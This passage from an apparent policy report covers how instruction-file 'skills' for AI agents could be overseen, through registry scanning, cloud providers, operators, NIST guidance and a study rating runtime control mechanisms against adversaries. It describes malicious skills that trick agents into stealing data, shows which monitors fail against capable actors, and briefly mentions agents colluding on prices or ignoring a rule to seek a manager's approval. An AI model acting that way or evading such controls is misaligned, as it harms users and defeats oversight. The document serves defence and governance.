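Pinning a skill doesn't pin the other software it downloads. Of the 2,871 listings in Pandey and colleagues' sample that relied on outside software, 99% left the version of at least one piece of that software unpinned. A skill's behavior could therefore change even if its own text stayed the same.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that gives an agent only the files, network connections and passwords it needs for a task. It limits the damage from a malicious skill that a scanner missed, but it protects less when the task requires sensitive access, such as reading a user's email. Registries can also test new skills by running them in a sandbox, but a single run shows only part of what a skill can do. Pandey and colleagues checked skills both by reading their files and by running them. The two methods found 336 possible threats in total but agreed on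 only 11.

Companies can avoid much of the false-alarm problem with an allow-list, which limits their agents to approved skills. A security team that couldn't read all 98,380 skills can read the 50 its staff need, and it knows what each one is for and who will use it. The main drawback is delay. If approval takes weeks, engineers will be tempted to copy files from each other, so the agent software has to enforce the list.

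### The registries' own rules

OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* bans ClawHub content "whose main purpose is abuse, deception, unsafe execution, or rights infringement". Its examples include account takeover, scams, covert monitoring, explicit sexual content and hidden installation requirements. Weapons are not on the list, though the general ban on abuse could cover them. The policy allows defensive security tools if their authors present them as intended for authorised use and keep a person in charge of approvals.

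OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* explains how ClawHub enforces these rules. Any signed-in user can report a listing. ClawHub can hide the listing while it investigates, remove it, or ban the publisher. Banned publishers can appeal. Each skill also gets an audit label, and OpenClaw tells users not to install anything labelled "Malicious". It calls the best label, "Pass", "reassuring" but says it "does not replace your own judgment."

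After the February attacks, ClawHub began scanning published skills with VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, and rescanning them daily. But Pandey and colleagues found no mention in ClawHub's documentation of a required review before publication.

The other registries differ in how they check skills. Three outside security companies audit the skills on skills.sh. Yang and colleagues list no scanner for SkillsMP or skills.rest. However, Pandey and colleagues report that SkillsMP's documentation describes a scan at installation, and Jiang and colleagues report that skills.rest promises both automated scanning and manual review. Nobody seems to have tested whether those checks take place. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) describes the distribution channels as shipping first and securing later.

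### Why scanning suits malicious skills better

A malicious skill does something its user would not agree to, and the evidence is often in the files. If a calculator skill sends passwords to a stranger, a reviewer can catch it by comparing the skill's description with what it does, without knowing who installed it.

That comparison doesn't work for harmful skills, because they behave as described. A skill for testing stolen passwords could help a company find weak accounts or help a thief break into them. The difference is whether the user has permission, which a registry can't check.

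Harmful skills seem to be much more common than malicious ones, so rarity is less of an obstacle to finding them. Applying a written policy is also feasible, since the two people who labelled skills for Jiang and colleagues agreed 93% of the time. Deciding what the policy should ban is harder. Pandey and colleagues found that roughly a third of the listings with any sign of a threat were openly published attack tools, and they describe the tools' place on a marketplace as "a policy question". Yang and colleagues counted flags for harmful content as false alarms because their scanners were meant to find malicious skills.

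A registry can reasonably ban skills with almost no legitimate use, such as one for running a scam, and use a scanner to find them.

### What removal achieves

If a registry only lists skills, removing one leaves the file on GitHub. ClawHub can stop downloads from its own servers, but not from copies elsewhere, and people who have already installed the skill still have it. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (Wu, Gong et al., 2026) found 67,264 public copies of just six popular skill collections, although only about a tenth showed any activity after their first few minutes. Of 1,126 sets of changes people made to copied skills, 18.6% added security-sensitive content. This content isn't necessarily malicious, but it means a check of the original may not hold for the copy.

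Removal still works fairly well against malicious skills, because attackers need unsuspecting people to find them, and a skill that no longer appears in searches loses most of its potential victims. Someone who wants a harmful skill has a reason to keep looking, so removal, like a legal ban, will mostly stop casual users. Registries also seem less willing to remove harmful skills. They removed all 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues reported, but only some of the harmful skills that Jiang and colleagues reported.

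Registries can achieve more by acting against publishers than by removing files one at a time. Among publishers of harmful skills, the most active 10% published 33% of such skills on ClawHub and 48% on skills.rest. Banning them would remove many files at once and make it harder for them to upload replacements, at least until they opened new accounts.

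## Who could oversee the use of instruction files, and with what powers?

Several kinds of organisation can oversee instruction files used with hosted models, but nobody can monitor a file used privately with an open-weight model. Goemans and colleagues describe four levels of oversight beyond testing the model. System governance covers products built on models, entity governance covers the organisations that make them, agent governance covers what agents may do, and cloud governance covers the computers they run on. They add societal resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm the other four don't prevent.

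### Companies that build products on models

A company that sells a coding assistant built on someone else's model chooses the scaffold, the tools and often the skills. It can test how they work together, which the model's developer can't do in advance. Goemans and colleagues argue that when a product is much more capable than the model inside it, the company selling the product is best placed to take at least some responsibility for the risk. For example, a company selling an agent with 200 skills for finding software flaws could test what the skills add and sell the most powerful ones only to verified customers.

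Most products don't need this treatment, and a regulator would struggle to find the few that do. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that the number of organisations using one Microsoft service for building on OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 to 18,000 during 2023. The paper uses "downstream developer" to mean anyone who modifies another developer's model, including by scaffolding it. Its examples of modifications include changing the prompt, so the term could cover many people who write skills.

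Williams and colleagues would put legal duties on downstream developers only if their modification is likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level and the duties would meaningfully reduce that risk. A law could identify these developers by a specific measure, such as their number of employees or the compute they used. This test would be easy to apply but would miss one person writing a dangerous skill on a laptop. A law could instead cover anyone with reason to believe their change creates an unacceptable risk. This test could include the person with the laptop, but many people writing harmless skills would be unsure whether the law applied to them.

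Downstream developers' duties could include registering with an authority, testing the modified model, adding safeguards and reporting incidents. To reduce this work, they might only have to show that their changes stay within the original developer's safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. But a developer who uses a model through a programming interface may not know enough about it to judge this. Compliance would also cost small companies proportionally more.

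The alternative is to make the original developers prepare for modifications. Some measures that Williams and colleagues list, such as blocking fine-tuning that uses more than 10% of the original training compute, would do nothing about skills. Others would work for skills too, including testing likely modifications, vetting customers and leaving a safety margin. But a strict duty to prepare might lead a developer to forbid useful modifications.

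Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for everyone and some duties for the original developers, followed by narrow duties for downstream modifiers if those measures prove insufficient. They found surprisingly few verified cases of a downstream modification causing harm, though they note that causation is hard to prove. Their order of priorities suits skills well, because a general duty on authors would fall mostly on people like the volunteers with the rain gauge.

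Goemans and colleagues point out that product liability, consumer protection and tort law (the law of civil wrongs) often already make a company responsible when a system it builds goes wrong. If a skill in an accounting product miscalculates a tax and customers have to pay penalties, those customers can seek compensation from the company even if no regulator has listed that kind of skill as dangerous.

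The case is harder if a customer installed the skill from a public registry. The error could come from the skill, the scaffold, the model or the customer's data, and the author may be anonymous or unable to pay. Liability also works only after harm happens, which is too late for a catastrophe.

### Large AI developers as organisations

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that rules for the most advanced AI should apply to large developers as companies, whichever models they make. Its sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one.

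Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a law requiring a report for every new model has to define "new", and that a developer can build a much stronger system by scaffolding or combining models it already has. They suggest that developers instead report at regular intervals on major new capabilities in any of their models or systems. Between reports, a developer would also have to disclose any major decision likely to increase capability substantially, whatever form it took. A developer that greatly improved its agent by adding a library of skills would have to disclose this, even though the weights and the training compute hadn't changed.

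Company-wide rules can also deal with dangerous combinations. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer with a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological data and a weaker model that has it. Each may be fairly safe alone, but the two together are not. A confidential skill containing the same data could take the weaker model's place.

California and New York already base some duties on a developer's revenue. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint from the advocacy group ARI, counts three states with laws on safety frameworks for frontier developers. According to Lawfare, the federal government is considering a self-regulatory organisation. In a design Lawfare describes, the organisation's rules would be legally binding on every frontier developer, and a company could appeal to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. Critics fear that the industry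 would capture such a body or that the body's rules would stifle development.

A developer might try to avoid the spending threshold by splitting itself into several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could deal with this because the law already has ways to treat related companies as one. They also think an attempt would be obvious, since so few companies are at the frontier. They are more worried that dangerous abilities could spread to models well behind the frontier, and write that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate those models.

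That spread has already begun for finding software flaws, since cheap models can find them in a good scaffold. Entity rules also can't make a large developer responsible for disclosing a skill that a stranger writes and never shares with the developer. These rules are most useful for skills and scaffolds that large developers build themselves.

### Cloud providers

Some cloud companies serve ready-made models, so the text of a customer's skill may pass through their systems. Companies that rent out hardware for customers to run their own models usually know who is paying and how much computing the customer uses, but not what text the models process.

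Cloud platforms already add their own controls, so a request can go through two companies' safeguards. Ansari reports that Google's platform logs prompts and responses for 60 days when customers use certain powerful models, including Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, whatever the model developer's policy on keeping data. Google also runs its own check for child abuse images on pictures that customers send to Anthropic's models.

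Governments could require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, as banks must. Ansari considers banking rules the closest existing model for overseeing AI in use, because they apply to huge numbers of small transactions. Banks also report suspicious activity, and officials adjust the reporting thresholds. A cloud company might similarly report a group of new accounts that all use the same exploit-writing skill.

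Goemans and colleagues suggest combining identity checks with automated checks of content and computing use. If a classifier flagged a customer's activity as dangerous and their computing use suddenly rose, the provider might be justified in inspecting specific logs. It would not need to if the activity fitted the known work of a verified customer, such as a security company.

The computing signal may be weak, because one attacker with a single rented chip would look like any other minor customer. Privacy is a bigger obstacle. Ansari points out that monitoring individual requests is legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and critics have argued that identity checks on cloud customers conflict with privacy rules. Where customers run their own models on rented hardware, checking content without exposing private data might also require better technology. Someone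 who owns a suitable computer avoids all these checks.

### Organisations that run agents

The operator of an agent, the person or organisation that sets it to work, usually knows more than anyone else about a skill's purpose. A bank that hires a security team knows that the team has permission to attack its network, but a registry or model provider can't easily confirm that permission. The operator also decides which files, accounts and tools the agent can use. A law could require operators in sensitive industries to limit that access, keep logs, have a person approve risky actions and use only reviewed skills.

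Giving each agent a unique identifier would help other people hold operators to account, because a website or another company's agent could check who was responsible for it. If an agent started trying stolen passwords, the website could block it and report the operator. The identifier would not reveal which instructions the agent was following, but operators could log the exact version of every skill it loads. After an incident, investigators could use those logs to find other agents with the same file.

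Goemans and colleagues want researchers to test groups of agents as well as single ones, because agents can collude or fail to coordinate in ways that a test of one agent would miss. For example, two companies' agents might each follow a sensible pricing skill and still push each other's prices up.

These measures depend on an honest operator. An attacker can run an agent without an identifier or steal somebody else's. Websites could refuse all unidentified agents, but an attacker's agent might pass for a person using a browser.

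### Official guidance on agents

American agencies spent much of 2026 on agent identity and security. In February the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a programme on how agents can identify themselves, work together and connect safely to existing systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury describes two related efforts: a NIST concept paper on identifying and authorising agents, and meetings at which CAISI would ask banks, schools and healthcare organisations about their problems with AI. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued a NIST series on the subject. Standards for identity and access can limit the damage from a bad skill even if nobody has recognised it as bad.

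The same month, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) set out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. They include monitoring for unexpected activity, preserving evidence, shutting down unwanted activity and notifying the government. The guidance defines an agent as a system with at least one model and scaffolding software that gives it tools, but does not mention skills or other instruction files in that definition.

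A second definition, of "control incidents", matters more for skills. The guidance covers only these incidents, in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed. If an agent steals data because its operator gave it a harmful skill, the theft is excluded because the operator directed it. If a malicious skill tricks the agent into the theft, it is excluded because an attacker directed it. The practices could still help an organisation respond to either event, but only if it recognises that they are useful beyond control incidents. Parnes (2026) makes a different criticism in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, arguing that NIST's approach leaves victims dangerously exposed.

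On 9 November NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agents and asked for comments by 18 December. That subject includes malicious skills but not most harmful ones, and the announcement mentions neither kind.

Officials also haven't settled who is responsible for what. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announces a report on a May meeting, lists the division of responsibilities among model developers, deployers and users as future work. The European Commission has called its thinking on agents preliminary.

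### How ready are the controls?

Technology for many of these controls already exists. Ansari examined 20 mechanisms that could govern a model while it is running: six for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement. They range from counting the tokens in each request to suspending a customer's access. Ansari drew the evidence from the documentation of four commercial platforms, run by Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

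Ansari found that 15 of the 20 mechanisms have a technical basis already in commercial use. Two more could be ready in about two or three years, two need perhaps five to ten years of research, and one is speculative. For the first 15, the rating shows only that a company sells or uses the underlying technology. For example, a provider may count tokens to bill customers without having any system for reporting suspicious use to a regulator.

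Ansari then rated each mechanism against 12 kinds of adversary, combining three levels of capability with four roles. The roles are the model's developer, the deployer that runs it, the user who sends requests and the fine-tuner who modifies it. These are the results for users and for the most capable deployer, such as a state:

| Adversary | Mechanisms rated adequate (of 20) |
|---|---|
| User with low capability | 13 |
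| User with medium capability | 6 |
| User with high capability | 3 |
| Deployer with high capability | 0 |

A state can run a model on its own servers, where it controls the logs, filters and off-switch. Three mechanisms still received a "partial" rating against such a state: secure hardware that proves which program is running, cryptographic signatures on an agent's tool calls, and limits on the number of requests. The rating for request limits seems too high, because a state with its own copy of a model doesn't need a provider's permission to send it more requests.

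Ansari lists Anthropic's skills among the mechanisms for controlling agents. A company can use a skill to give an agent rules, for example that it must ask a manager before making a payment. But the model might misread or ignore that rule. A payment system that rejects any request without the manager's approval is a much stronger control, because it doesn't depend on the model following the text.

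The ratings have several weaknesses, most of which Ansari acknowledges. One person assigned them. A second person checked the readiness ratings of seven mechanisms, agreeing on five and differing by one step on the other two. Nobody independently checked the ratings of how well mechanisms hold up against adversaries. Ansari also searched the platforms' documents by keyword instead of reading them in full, and Amazon's guide alone has about 4,800 pages. The documents date from May 2026 and don't cover open-weight models that people run themselves. The exact counts are therefore uncertain, but the explanation for the zero for the most capable deployer doesn't depend on fine judgements.

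Ansari also judged that ten of the mechanisms could be main tools for cloud platforms and model marketplaces, seven for a national regulator, five for an international agreement and one for industry self-regulation. Cloud platforms can make good use of many mechanisms because they can act on every request that passes through them. A regulator could therefore achieve a lot by placing duties on a few large platforms, but those duties would cover only the models that run on them.

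### Protecting likely targets

Protective measures at the target can work even if nobody finds the skill or knows who is using it. For example, laboratories often buy DNA from companies that make it to order, and these companies can check whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous organism. The US government's AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to use suppliers with robust screening, according to Goemans and colleagues. A group with an excellent skill for designing a pathogen may still need to buy DNA, and the supplier can refuse the order whether the plan came from a skill, a textbook or an expert.

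That requirement doesn't stop a group without federal funding from looking for a supplier with weaker checks, and some dangerous projects may not need made-to-order DNA. Wider screening rules would close part of this gap, especially if other countries adopted them too.

In cybersecurity, the equivalent is to fix flaws before attackers find them and make the remaining ones harder to exploit. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that if dangerous abilities spread widely, society should invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and that defenders will need frontier models to do it. Governments could require power companies and hospitals to install urgent fixes by a deadline and keep backups attackers can't reach.

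Protection is expensive, and potential victims, who did not create the risk, bear much of the cost. It is also slow. A maintainer may fix a flaw in a day, but a hospital can take months to update a machine that it can't easily switch off. Governments also need to know where society is most exposed. A research programme at the UK AI Security Institute studies how people use AI and what problems could follow, such as agents destabilising financial markets.

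### Three cases

The table shows who could act in three situations.

| Who could act | A company uses a skill on a hosted model | A hobbyist publishes a dual-use skill | A hostile group privately runs an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of AI products | Can test and restrict the product | Only if they add the skill to a product | No |
| Large AI developers | Can monitor and limit use | Can limit later use on their hosted models | Only before they release the weights |
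| Cloud providers | Can check the customer and the activity | Can limit later use on their services | Only if the group rents hardware |
| Operators of agents | Can choose skills and limit access | Later users can control their own agents | No, because the group is the operator |
| Defenders of targets | Can limit the damage if something goes wrong | Can make misuse harder | Can block or withstand an attack |

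Oversight is easiest when, for example, an insurance company uses a skill on a hosted model to assess claims, because everyone involved is identifiable and insurance law already applies. If the skill wrongly rejects valid claims, the insurer should answer to its customers first, since it chose the skill and the task. It can then seek compensation from whoever supplied the skill.

New rules for such companies could easily become too broad. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required businesses to write impact assessments for AI that materially affects people's access to jobs or services. By their reading, a company might have needed one just for advertising a job on social media. A rule for the insurer would do better to focus on the final decision about a claim than on every file the agent reads.

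Suppose a hobbyist publishes a skill that finds devices on a network that still have their factory passwords. It could help a company secure its offices or a burglar break into cameras. The hobbyist spends far too little to count as a large developer, and may never run the skill on a hosted model. A registry can remove the file, and prosecutors can act if they can prove criminal intent. A duty on downstream developers might apply, but it would require the hobbyist to predict what strangers will do with the skill.

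It makes more sense to oversee the people who use that skill. An employer can allow the skill only on its own network, and a model provider can ask for proof of permission before helping with a large scan. Camera makers could remove the underlying problem by giving every device a different password.

The hostile group is the hardest to oversee because it has an open-weight model, a private collection of skills and its own hardware. Laws on downstream developers may apply to it, but no regulator would see it break them. The model's developer could have tested the model more cautiously before releasing the weights, and chip controls may limit how many agents the group can run. Beyond that, police and intelligence agencies have to find the group by ordinary means, such as using informants and tracing payments.

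The group still has to act outside its own computers. It may need to buy DNA, move money or log in to somebody else's network, and each step involves an organisation that can refuse. For example, if a power company's staff must use a physical security key to log in, the group's agent can't get in with a stolen password alone, however good its skills are.
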